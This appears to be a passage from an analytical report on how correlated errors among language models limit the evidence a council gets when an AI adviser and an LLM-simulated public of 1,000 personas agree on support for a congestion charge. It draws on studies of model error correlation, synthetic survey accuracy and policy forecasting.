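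### Shared gaps, shared settings and a liking for "A"

Language models may make the same mistakes because the same facts are missing from their training text. Ali (2026) tested part of this idea in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. If several models lacked the same piece of knowledge, their answers to the questions that depend on it should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali looked for such groups of questions after accounting for each question's difficulty and each model's overall skill.

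Within a single model, Ali found no such groups when the program drew each answer separately. They appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models and 500 multiple-choice questions, the largest pattern was tied to the letter of the correct answer and had little to do with the question's subject. It came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

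Ali then reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. What remained was barely distinguishable from chance and came mostly from a few models, including pairs of successive versions of the same model.

This result is consistent with the high values of φ, because Ali's test first removes the effect of difficult questions, which make Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail together. The test also uses only whether each answer is right, so it can't detect two models choosing the same wrong option. The result still weakens the case for blaming shared gaps in knowledge, although with only 24 models the test could easily have missed a gap that affected a few questions.

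Ali's result also favours comparing answers across models. For one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B, the answers of two larger models flagged its errors better than 100 of its own repeated answers did.

A bias toward certain letters probably isn't the main reason that larger models share errors. Kohli's judges answered in words and were just as correlated after the labels changed order. Li and colleagues reordered the options for one judge at a time, and in 86 of 91 comparisons its errors were still more similar to the other judges' than they would have been if the labels had been changed at random. The council should still vary the order of "yes" and "no" in its prompts. If "yes" always comes first, a bias toward the first option could push the adviser and all 1,000 personas toward the same answer, and this is easy to check.

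### People make correlated errors too

Human raters also miss the same items. Kohli estimated the effective number for groups of ten people on the three sentence tasks at 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0. These figures imply an average φ of about 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The answer key was the majority opinion of the same people, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake becomes the correct answer, and every model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong. Kohli also drew the ten human labels for each item separately from the full set of 100. This captures the effect of difficult items but not any similarity between particular people, such as classmates who learned the same rule, so the human figures could be too optimistic.

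Ambiguous items don't account for the models' correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent models.

### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts are closer to the council's problem than multiple-choice questions are, because nobody can look up the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. The events had already been decided, so Spiro could calculate each model's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from its probability. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. By the usual formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

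The 0.77 is hard to interpret because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. If two programs each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.75, almost the same as Spiro's figure. This is because both errors are negative or zero when an event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't. The human range is a fair comparison only if it was calculated the same way on similar questions.

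A better test would measure the correlation between the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The two random programs would then have a correlation of zero within each group, as conditional independence given the truth requires. Any remaining correlation between the models would show that they tend to be misled by the same questions.

The same problem affects the third dataset in Kim and colleagues' study, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The typical correlation between the errors of models from different companies was about 0.65, but those errors were calculated by subtracting the same person's rating from every model's score, so any oddity in that rating became a shared error. A noisier standard also changed one of Li and colleagues' results. When they estimated human opinion from five labels per item instead of 100,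 their measure of the panel's variety on one task fell from 4.2 people to 3.4, although the models' answers were the same.

For forecasts of COVID-19 cases, we can measure directly how much averaging helped instead of inferring it from a correlation. The forecasts came from 28 epidemic models, not language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the typical model's average error was 13% below a simple baseline's, while the combined forecast's was 34% below. The paper calculates that 28 unbiased models with unrelated errors would have given a 97% improvement. That seems too high, because the calculation appears to divide the error by 28, which is correct for squared errors but not for the absolute errors used here. Dividing by √28 gives about 84%. The actual gain is still far smaller, roughly what averaging fewer than two independent, unbiased models would have given.

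Spiro also found, independently of the correlation, that all three language models gave "yes" too high a probability, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. If newer models also overestimate the probability of "yes" on questions about public support, the adviser and the simulated public could both answer yes for a reason unrelated to the congestion charge.

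Spiro suggests that the models learned this from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus also overestimated the chance of "yes" on many of the same topics. The human and model patterns had a correlation of 0.87, but across only five topics that could easily be a coincidence, and the pattern disappeared in later questions. The human forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models', with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. For questions like these, a forecast from experienced people would therefore have been a better second opinion than one from another language model.

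## How many real people is a simulated public worth?

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would usually come within three points of the city's true level of support. But the council's 1,000 personas all get their answers from one language model, which can be wrong about the city.

When opinion is fairly evenly divided, a random sample of n people has a typical error of about 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 people and 1.6 for 1,000. Adding personas shrinks the simulation's random noise in the same way, but it doesn't close the gap between the share that the model gives for this question and the real one. If the typical size of that gap over many similar questions is m points, a random sample is equally precise when 50/√n = m, so

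equivalent number of people = 2,500 / m².

With m = 8, the simulated public is about as precise as 39 randomly sampled people. This is the same ceiling that limits any average of correlated forecasts, now expressed in real respondents. Smaller simulations fall further below it because of their own noise:

| Personas | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 39 |

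Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found a similar plateau when it tried to build the best simulated poll it could. In its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

The council's 56% is 6 points above the 50% mark. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 8 points, the chance that most residents really support the charge is about 77%. Someone who treated the personas as 1,000 real people would use a typical error of 1.6 points and put the chance at over 99.9%.

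| Model's typical error | Equivalent number of people | Chance of a true majority, given 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | 99.9% |
| 4 points | 156 | 93% |
| 8 points | 39 | 77% |
| 10 points | 25 | 73% |
| 15 points | 11 | 66% |

### What the 77% takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the model's errors average zero over similar questions. If the model overstates support by 6 points on average, the best estimate of real support is 50%, and the chance of a majority is also 50%.

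It also assumes that the council knows nothing else about likely support. If support for comparable charges elsewhere averaged 45%, with a typical spread of 10 points between cities, the council should combine that evidence with the simulation's result. The best estimate is then 51.7%, and the chance of a majority drops to 61%.

Researchers usually measure a model's error against a survey from about the same date, but the council wants to know about support six months after the charge starts. If opinion typically moves by 6 points in the meantime, in an unpredictable direction, an 8-point error becomes a 10-point error and the simulated public is worth 25 people. Under the same assumption, a real survey of 1,000 residents today would be worth only about 65 people interviewed at the right time.

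"Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Many studies instead report the average size of the misses, which is smaller. For errors that follow a bell curve, an average miss of 8 points corresponds to a typical error of 10, so the simulated public would be worth 25 people, not the 39 you would get by treating 8 as the typical error.

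### People hidden inside the model

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) ask, in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, how many simulated answers someone can safely use. Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question and the model says yes 60% of the time. An interval calculated from six simulated answers is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, the interval is narrow, but it is centered near 60% and excludes the true 40%.

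Their method looks for the best compromise, using past questions that real people have answered:

1. For each past question, have the model produce a large number of simulated answers.
2. Calculate an interval from the first k of them and check whether it contains the average of the real answers.
3. Raise k until the intervals miss on too many questions, then use the last k that was still safe.

For a 95% interval, the method allows misses on only 2.5% of the past questions, instead of 5%. The real answers also come from a sample, so when an interval misses the true value, their average can still land inside it up to about half the time. Halving the limit accounts for this.

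To turn k into a number of people, Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre with a fixed staff drawn at random from the population. Each request to the model is like a call that one of the staff answers. After thousands of calls, we would know the staff's average opinion very precisely, but it would still differ from the population's average by as much as any other random sample of that size. The estimated number of staff is k divided by a factor that the method uses to widen its intervals.

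The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini, on 385 questions from US opinion surveys and 412 school mathematics questions. On the mathematics questions, the models played pupils to predict what share of real pupils would answer correctly. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where it was worth about 58 real people. On mathematics, every model was worth about 20 or fewer.

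Both figures are probably too high. The argument for reading the result as a headcount works best with ordinary intervals, but the experiments used a wider kind that remains valid for small samples. A wider interval can cover a larger error, so more simulated answers pass. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the study's scale from −1 to 1, the interval at 58 people extends 0.59 in each direction, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary one. At 20 people, the interval for a mathematics question extends more than 50 percentage points in each direction, which rules out very little. The figures are more useful for comparing models than as headcounts.

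The method would still protect the council from false precision, provided it had real survey results for enough similar questions. With 50 past questions, the proof guarantees only that a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 75% of the time. In the experiments, which used more than 200 questions to choose k, coverage was close to the target or above it. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions like the past ones, so it wouldn't apply to a question about a congestion charge if all the past questions were about schools and policing.

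### Errors on policy questions

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) has the most detailed comparison on policy. It uses 30 questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and tariffs, from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. Language models answered as each respondent, based on a description of that person, and the paper compares the simulated level of support with the real one. The abstract mentions 18 models, but the table of errors lists about 30.

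The average miss ranged from 8 to 24 points. We can combine each model's average miss with the spread of its misses to get the typical error, and convert that into people:

| Model | Average miss | Typical error | Equivalent number of people | Right majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.2 points | 10.9 points | 21 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.0 points | 11.7 points | 18 | 87% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.2 points | 13.4 points | 14 | 83% |
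| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 points | 18.9 points | 7 | 90% |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 24.1 points | 27.7 points | 3 | 67% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest typical error of all the models, so no model was worth 39 people on these questions. The newer Gemini 3 Flash was slightly less accurate, and Shor and colleagues saw too little improvement over time to expect new models to solve the problem. They chose 2021 partly so that every model's training data would cover the period. That data may therefore have included these results, and the models' errors on a new question could be larger.

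The last column appears to give the share of the 30 issues on which the simulated majority matched the real one. GPT-5 mini had a much larger typical error than Gemini 2.0 Flash but got the majority right more often. This can happen if a model exaggerates majorities. If it predicts 95% when the real figure is 65%, it misses by 30 points but still gets the majority right. For the council's yes-or-no question, the right-majority score is more relevant than the average miss, though it is most useful on issues where opinion is lopsided. If the simulated figure is 56%, the real one may be close to 50%, where a small error is enough to reverse the answer.

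A total can also look accurate because large errors for subgroups cancel. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 10 points for all respondents together, but 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. If the council wants to know whether drivers in the outer districts will accept the charge, the error for the whole city is a poor guide to the error for those drivers.

Shor and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 200 profiles 100 times, changing only the order in which each profile listed its facts. The highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question. Estimated support for joining a Pacific trade agreement ranged from 44% to 58%, so the order could determine whether the estimate showed a majority. Some of this variation may come from randomness in the model's answers, which averaging over 200 profiles doesn't fully remove. A council that runs one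 prompt once won't see the variation, whatever its source.

The Pew Research Center, a large US survey organisation, has reached similar conclusions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared high-quality polls with surveys of "digital twins", simulated people built from data about real ones. The twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, especially for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, as the simulated Canadians described earlier did.

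Verasight's tests suggest that the error depends heavily on how familiar the question is. Its best simulated poll was about 2 points off on approval of President Trump, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. If those were typical errors for each kind of question, the simulated public would be worth 625 people on familiar questions and 15 on newer or less prominent ones. A charge in one city is more like the less prominent questions, so the council's 56% would imply only a 68% chance of a majority.

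Errors were again larger for subgroups. Verasight's first study came within 4 points on familiar political questions, but its subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups, according to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, which includes an 11.3-point error on immigration, found that having GPT-5 reason step by step didn't reliably help.

Verasight has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated respondents, and Pew's reputation depends on interviewing people. But Shor and colleagues, who are university researchers, found errors that were no smaller.

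### Fourteen Senate races

A stricter test uses an outcome that hadn't happened yet when the model answered. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races. Five weeks before the election, they had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimate how each persona would vote. They then used preliminary results to compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of polling averages from the same day.

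| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These errors are in the margin between the candidates, so they aren't directly comparable to the 8 points assumed for the council. If a candidate's share is 4 points too high, the opponent's is 4 points too low, and the margin is off by 8. The typical error in one candidate's share is therefore about 4.2 points for the simulated respondents and 3.2 for the polling averages, which makes them worth about 145 and 244 people respectively.

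Simulation did much better here than on the policy questions, partly because Verasight had weighted its personas to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party loyalty. Much of the accuracy may come from those real votes and interviews, and the council has no earlier vote on its charge to weight by. Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for the method.

The polls' figure is only 244, although polling averages usually draw on far more interviews than that, so the accuracy of real surveys is limited too. The people who answer polls differ from those who don't, and some voters change their minds in the last five weeks. Comparing the personas with a perfect random sample would be unfair, because no pollster can obtain one.

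Fourteen races in one election, all affected by the same national mood, can't show that polls are generally better. With each method's average lean removed, the typical error would have been 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, a small difference, but nobody could have subtracted those leans before election day.

The shared lean matters most for the council. Both methods were too favourable to Republicans, so their agreement would not have revealed the error. A poll of real people can have the same error as a simulation, but it at least adds new information about what those people think.

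### Where simulated people do better

The more encouraging results mostly come from simulations that start with detailed information about real people. Gallup, another large polling company, is testing a system built by the start-up Simile (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, and Simile turns each interview into a simulated respondent. Early estimates for the general population, particularly on questions close to the interview topics, were near enough to the real answers for Gallup to continue.

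Gallup has not yet defined "close enough" numerically, so we can't convert this result into an equivalent number of real people. It also says it won't use simulated answers for its published estimates of public opinion. This kind of simulation has an advantage over the council's, because 1,000 interviews contain information that was never in the training text. The council would have to interview its own residents to get the same benefit, and it could ask them about the charge in those interviews.

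Simile's founders had earlier helped develop the method at Stanford. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins made from interviews with more than 1,000 people were 85% as accurate on a standard US social survey as people are at repeating their own answers. If people gave the same answer twice 80% of the time, a twin would match its human 68% of the time. That is impressive for an individual, but it doesn't determine the error for a whole city. The city's total of yes answers would be exactly right if the 32% of answers that are wrong erred equally often in both directions, but it could be far too high if most of them erred towards yes.

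Training on survey data also helps. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained small open models on real answers to a European survey about personal values. They measured the distance between the simulated and real spread of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. For one model, training reduced this distance from 0.084 to 0.014 on familiar questions in new countries, and from 0.078 to 0.038 when both the questions and the countries were new. Training on only 1,000 respondents reduced it less on new questions, from 0.073 to 0.054. A model trained on surveys about congestion charges in other cities might therefore do noticeably better than the council's, if enough such surveys exist.

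Models may also be better at predicting how opinion responds to a message than at predicting the level of opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in many such experiments correlated strongly with the measured effects. But correlation ignores scale. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* notes that models tend to get the direction of many effects right but overestimate their size.

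So the personas might be a reasonable guide to which version of the charge residents will like more. If support among the personas rises from 56% to 68% when the city promises to spend the money on buses, the promise probably helps. But if real support starts at 46% and the true effect is a third as large, the promise raises it only to 50%.

### Do different models miss in the same direction?

Two models that each have a typical error of 8 points are together worth 78 real people if their errors are uncorrelated, 52 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 43 if it is 0.8.

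We can't tell from Shor and colleagues' overall results which of these is closest, because they give the size of each model's error on the 30 questions but not its direction. The results by political party are more informative. All of the models had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. When Shor and colleagues placed every respondent on a single scale of political opinion, 26 of 27 models appear to have put the two parties further apart than they really are. The models come from many companies, so using a second supplier would probably not have removed either problem.

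Verasight found that averaging models didn't help, which also suggests that the models share errors. This evidence is indirect, since an average can fail to beat the best model simply because the others are much less accurate. Pew Research Center also finds that, across studies, simulated answers tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement.

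Other errors change direction from one test to the next. Verasight's first study compared several models with a poll of 1,500 US adults. The models missed by 4 to 23 points on approval of Trump and on which party people would vote for, and even the best one overstated disapproval of Trump, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. A year later, in the Senate races, the simulated voters were too Republican. They also understated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Pew's digital twins exaggerated them. The models, personas and questions all differed between these tests, so any of them could explain the reversals.

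The council therefore can't assume that a model's political lean in one study will apply to questions about the congestion charge, or that two models' leans will be in opposite directions and cancel out. It would need both models' signed errors on the same past transport measures, which a list of average misses doesn't include.

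## How much should agreement between an adviser and a simulated public raise confidence?

Suppose the adviser and the simulated public are each right about 70% of the time on questions like the council's. If one language model produces both the advice and the simulated answers, their agreement should probably raise the council's confidence that most residents will support the charge from 70% to about 74%. This estimate assumes an error correlation, φ, of 0.6, which is a judgement because nobody appears to have measured φ between a model's policy advice and the answers of a simulated public.

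### One model behind both answers

The same language model produced both the adviser's forecast and the personas' answers. Its developer trained it on what journalists, researchers and campaigners had written about the charges in Stockholm, London and other cities.

The city's residents influenced the two answers only through what they had already published and what the officials put in the prompts. The simulated public's answer was produced in the same way as the adviser's, except for the persona descriptions and the wording of the question. The council should therefore count the simulated public as one more predictor, not 1,000, and expect it to repeat many of the adviser's mistakes.

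The personas may also vary less than their descriptions suggest. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, 50 times each. In 57 of them, the answer never changed. Real people who fit one description would disagree, so a persona that always gives the same answer can't represent them. When the researchers asked the model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its replies. In all three model families they could compare, training a model to follow instructions made this problem worse.

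### Plausible values of φ

Jang and colleagues also come closest to directly measuring how an adviser's errors relate to a simulated public's, because they used GPT-4o for both jobs on the same 100 questions from Pew surveys. In one request per question, it estimated how the public as a whole would answer, much as the adviser does. In separate requests, it answered as each of 100 personas. The size of the error in the direct estimate was essentially unrelated to the size of the personas' error (correlation 0.008).

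φ depends on whether both predictors get the majority wrong, not on how far off they are, so this result doesn't imply that φ = 0. Suppose real support for each of two measures is 45%. For the first measure, the direct estimate is 55% and the personas give 90%. For the second, the direct estimate is 65% and the personas give 60%. The direct estimate is further off on the second measure and the personas are further off on the first, yet both methods wrongly predict a majority for both measures.

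The same experiment suggests that personas are the weaker predictor. On average, 46% of the personas' answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 22% for the direct estimate. Choosing personas to match the survey respondents did not help. If the adviser were right 70% of the time and the simulated public only 60%, agreement at φ = 0.6 would leave the council's confidence at 0.685, slightly below the 0.70 it would have from the adviser's answer alone. With those accuracies, agreement raises confidence only if φ is below about 0.47, so the estimate of 0.74 may be too high.

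Other experiments help narrow the range, and asking one model the same question twice gives the highest values. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models forecast the results of experiments twice, and the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by about 0.01 standard deviations between runs, while their average error was about 0.10, so the second run repeated nearly all of the first run's error.

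Different prompts make errors less correlated. In the Amazon study of product descriptions, judges that ran on one model with different prompts had an average φ of 0.53. The adviser and the personas answer quite different questions, which could lower φ further. But what they have to predict isn't in any document in the prompt, so they rely more on what the model learned in training, which could raise φ.

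On the classification tasks described earlier, the average φ was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.34 to 0.39 for models from different families, though another study found an average of 0.56 for three leading models. Still, forecasts from different developers' models seem to contain some separate information. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to allocate five forecasts per question on a Metaculus tournament was to split them among four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

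The table applies these values to the council's question, assuming every predictor is right 70% of the time. The adviser makes 30 mistakes in 100 such questions, and the last column shows how many of them the second predictor would contradict.

| Second predictor | Plausible φ | φ used here | Confidence after agreement | Adviser's mistakes contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser again, with the same prompt | 0.9 or more | 0.95 | 0.704 | 1 |
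| A simulated public on the same model | 0.5–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.740 | 8 |
| A simulated public on a model of the same family | 0.4–0.7 | 0.5 | 0.753 | 10 or 11 |
| A simulated public on another developer's model | 0.3–0.6 | 0.4 | 0.767 | 13 |
| A survey of real residents | 0–0.3 | 0.1 | 0.822 | 19 |
| Any predictor with unrelated errors | 0 | 0 | 0.845 | 21 |

All the ranges for actual predictors are judgements, because the measurements behind them come from other tasks, and no measurement exists for the survey. An adviser and a survey could err together if both missed a change in public mood in the six months after the charge starts, or if residents asked a chatbot about the charge before answering. Spiro looked for chatbot influence on human forecasters after the release of ChatGPT and found no clear sign of it, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it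 estimated.

The survey's row probably understates the value of a survey, since a well-run one should be right more than 70% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, agreement at φ = 0.1 would raise the council's confidence to 0.88.

### From public support to the recommendation

Suppose the council would recommend the charge only if residents support it, traffic falls and revenue covers the costs. Suppose also that the last two conditions each have a probability of 0.8, independently of each other and of public support. The probability that all three hold is then 0.70 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.45. Agreement at φ = 0.6 raises the probability of public support to 0.74 and the probability that all three hold to 0.47. Even agreement from a second predictor with unrelated errors would raise the probability that all three hold only to 0.54.

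The three conditions are probably not independent, because residents may like the charge more if traffic falls. The probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, depending on how they are related. But if the simulated public's answer bears on the other two conditions only through public support, agreement can't raise that probability by more than the four percentage points it adds to the probability of public support.

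A more serious problem is that the two figures of 0.8 may come from the same adviser. If the model is too optimistic about congestion charges in general, all three probabilities are too high, and a yes from the personas does not correct the other two.

What the council stands to gain or lose determines the break-even probability of success, at which introducing the charge is just worth the risk. Agreement raises the estimated probability of success from 0.45 to 0.47, so it changes the decision only if the break-even probability lies between those figures. If the simulation predicted opposition, the probability of majority support would fall to 0.50 and the product to 0.32, so disagreement would change the decision if the break-even probability were anywhere between 0.32 and 0.45.

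At φ = 0.6, the adviser and the simulated public disagree on about 17% of questions, and most of the simulation's value comes from these disagreements. Out of 100 questions, the simulated public would contradict about eight of the adviser's 70 correct answers and about eight of its 30 mistakes. So if the simulated public's answer is no, that is a reason to investigate further but not enough reason to cancel the charge.

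*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026), a paper from the consultancy PwC, proposes that simulated people could forecast the traffic as well, and lists congestion pricing among the uses. The researchers tested the idea on data from the Covid-19 pandemic in the United Arab Emirates. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite play ten personas and estimate how likely each was to go to work, use public transport and so on, then fitted those estimates to records of real movement. On later dates, the average error across six kinds of activity was 20.7% smaller than a conventional statistical model's.

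That gain came from a single category, trips to workplaces, where the statistical model's error was 70 points and the personas' was 8. Across the other five categories, the personas' average error was 18% larger than the statistical model's, and on public transport it was 36% larger. Without fitting to real data, the personas' overall error tripled. A city that has never had a charge has no local records of how people respond to one, so its simulation would depend on data from elsewhere.

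### Tests on policies with known results

The accuracies of 70% and 80% are assumptions, but tests on past policies give some idea of whether they are reasonable. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026), four models predicted the effects of 40 policies that researchers had already evaluated. The models were right 79.6% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 67.6% for GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for GPT-5.2.

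Fourteen of the 40 questions were yes-or-no questions, like the council's, and the models answered those correctly 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer was no for at least 13 of the 14, so a program that always answered no would have scored at least 93%. On the other 26, where the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were correct 69.3% of the time.

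Asking each question ten times and taking the majority answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to make the same mistake each time. In one of the two hardest cases, a daycare centre fined parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. In the other, laws that let people carry concealed handguns increased violent crime. The figures in He's paper imply that GPT-5.2 was right on these two cases at least 78% of the time, while the other three models together were right at most about 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing among three options. Anyone who compared those three models would often have found them agreeing on the wrong answer.

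One of He's prompts falsely stated that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. The models' accuracy on the 26 harder questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34% with this prompt. If council officials mention the 56% before they ask the adviser for its forecast, they may create the agreement themselves, so they should collect the two answers separately.

Some correct answers may have come from memory, because He chose cases prominent enough to appear in the models' training text. Accuracy did not rise with a study's citation count, which He takes as a sign that the models were doing more than recalling results. This is weak evidence, since nearly all the cases are well known.

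In GPS-Bench, Le and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which AI laws and regulations passed. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on measures that passed and on measures that failed. The model scored 0.80 with the text of the measure alone and 0.89 when the prompt included earlier events, such as previous attempts to legislate. But a simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so knowing where a measure came from was more useful than reading its full text. The council could make a similar comparison by checking how often charges in comparable cities won majority support.

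Le and colleagues also had models predict whether a policy would help or harm each affected group. A single forecast covering all the groups scored 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When separate agents each played one group, with the same evidence divided among them, the score fell to 0.65. Three rounds of messages between the agents raised it to 0.70. As in the Pew experiment, asking the model directly worked better than having it play the people concerned.

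These scores come partly from old models, including a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Newer models' training data may include the outcomes. Only three failed measures were recent enough for a clean test of predictions about whether a measure would pass, so Le and colleagues left that test out of their main results. Instead, they have stored 68 predictions about pending measures and plan to score them after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

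Vivalt's study is much closer to advice on a new policy, because every result became public after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 studies from May 2026 onwards, using only the researchers' preregistered plans. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other studies. This shows that a language model can forecast the effects of policies and other interventions without having seen the results.

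Public support for a congestion charge is still a different kind of question. Nearly all of Vivalt's studies were randomised experiments with unusually detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. An experiment keeps the treatment fixed, while the council may add exemptions, an opposition party may campaign against the charge, and a bus strike may spoil its first month. The forecasts were also about the size of an effect, and a model can predict quite accurately how much a discount would raise support but still be wrong about whether support passes 50%.

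The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 75% to 83%, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The council could therefore ask the adviser for a range as well as a yes. If the range for support is 40% to 65%, officials have a warning that the yes is uncertain, and that warning doesn't depend on a second predictor.

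### Whether simulations belong in the decision

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that simulations should inform consequential decisions only under three conditions. First, officials must not treat a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical finding. Second, the people it represents must help design, check and interpret it. Third, identifiable people must answer for each choice, with independent validation and a formal way for residents to contest the results.

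Part of their case is that nobody can validate these forecasts in the usual way, because we never observe what would have happened under a policy that the government rejected. The council has this problem only if it drops the charge. If it introduces the charge, a survey six months later will show whether the two predictions were right. A record built up over many cities would therefore cover only those that introduced a charge. Support probably already looked likely in those cities, so a simulation that always predicted support could do very well on such a record.

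Luo and colleagues also warn that a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record. Agreement makes this worse, because if the minutes state that two analyses found majority support, a later reader can't tell that both came from one model. Luo and colleagues demand a traceable account of who ran what, which would fix this with little effort.

Their case for participation rests largely on people's right to shape decisions about their lives, but they also argue that residents can spot false assumptions that technical reviewers miss. The second reason matters for φ because a night-shift worker in an outer district may know things about the buses that aren't in the training text, and so can correct a mistake that the adviser and the personas share.

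Officials who have used simulations give a more favourable account. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The first simulation, of rumours spreading online during a lockdown, failed to convince the team because there was nothing to check it against. The researchers then switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium where the university holds its graduation ceremony every year.

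The researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and built a simulation of it with about 13,000 students, relatives and coordinators. The team began to trust the simulation when it reproduced the 20 minutes the crowd normally takes to leave, and used it to compare emergency plans. Moving the coordinators, which the team had considered first, made little difference, but opening an extra exit cut the simulated evacuation time by 23%. The team adopted two proposals about training and procedures and sent the proposal for an extra exit to a feasibility review.

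This is good evidence that officials found the simulation useful, but nobody has tested whether the changes make an evacuation safer. The crowd at the ceremony was also calm, so the match supports the simulation's treatment of aisles and exits much more than its treatment of people who have just heard a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed behaviour in a real emergency.

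The congestion charge is a harder case. Li and colleagues think simulations are most likely to be worthwhile when officials can observe a recurring baseline, control the thing they might change and discuss the results in practical terms. The council controls the design of its charge, but it has no earlier charges to observe. It could at least start by simulating a past decision for which it has survey results, such as an increase in parking fees. If the simulation matched the survey closely, that would justify some trust in the personas' views on transport costs, though less in their reaction to something the city has never tried.

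Simulated people may be better at predicting differences than levels. The GPT-4 study behind that idea, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

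*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) is much more critical of simulated respondents but reaches a compatible conclusion. The best of 37 models scored 0.81 for overall resemblance to human answers, about the same as a statistical model fitted to other respondents (0.82) and below the same people's real answers (0.89). The models also had similar faults, which added up instead of cancelling out. Even so, the study accepts using simulated respondents in a pilot to find the direction of an effect.

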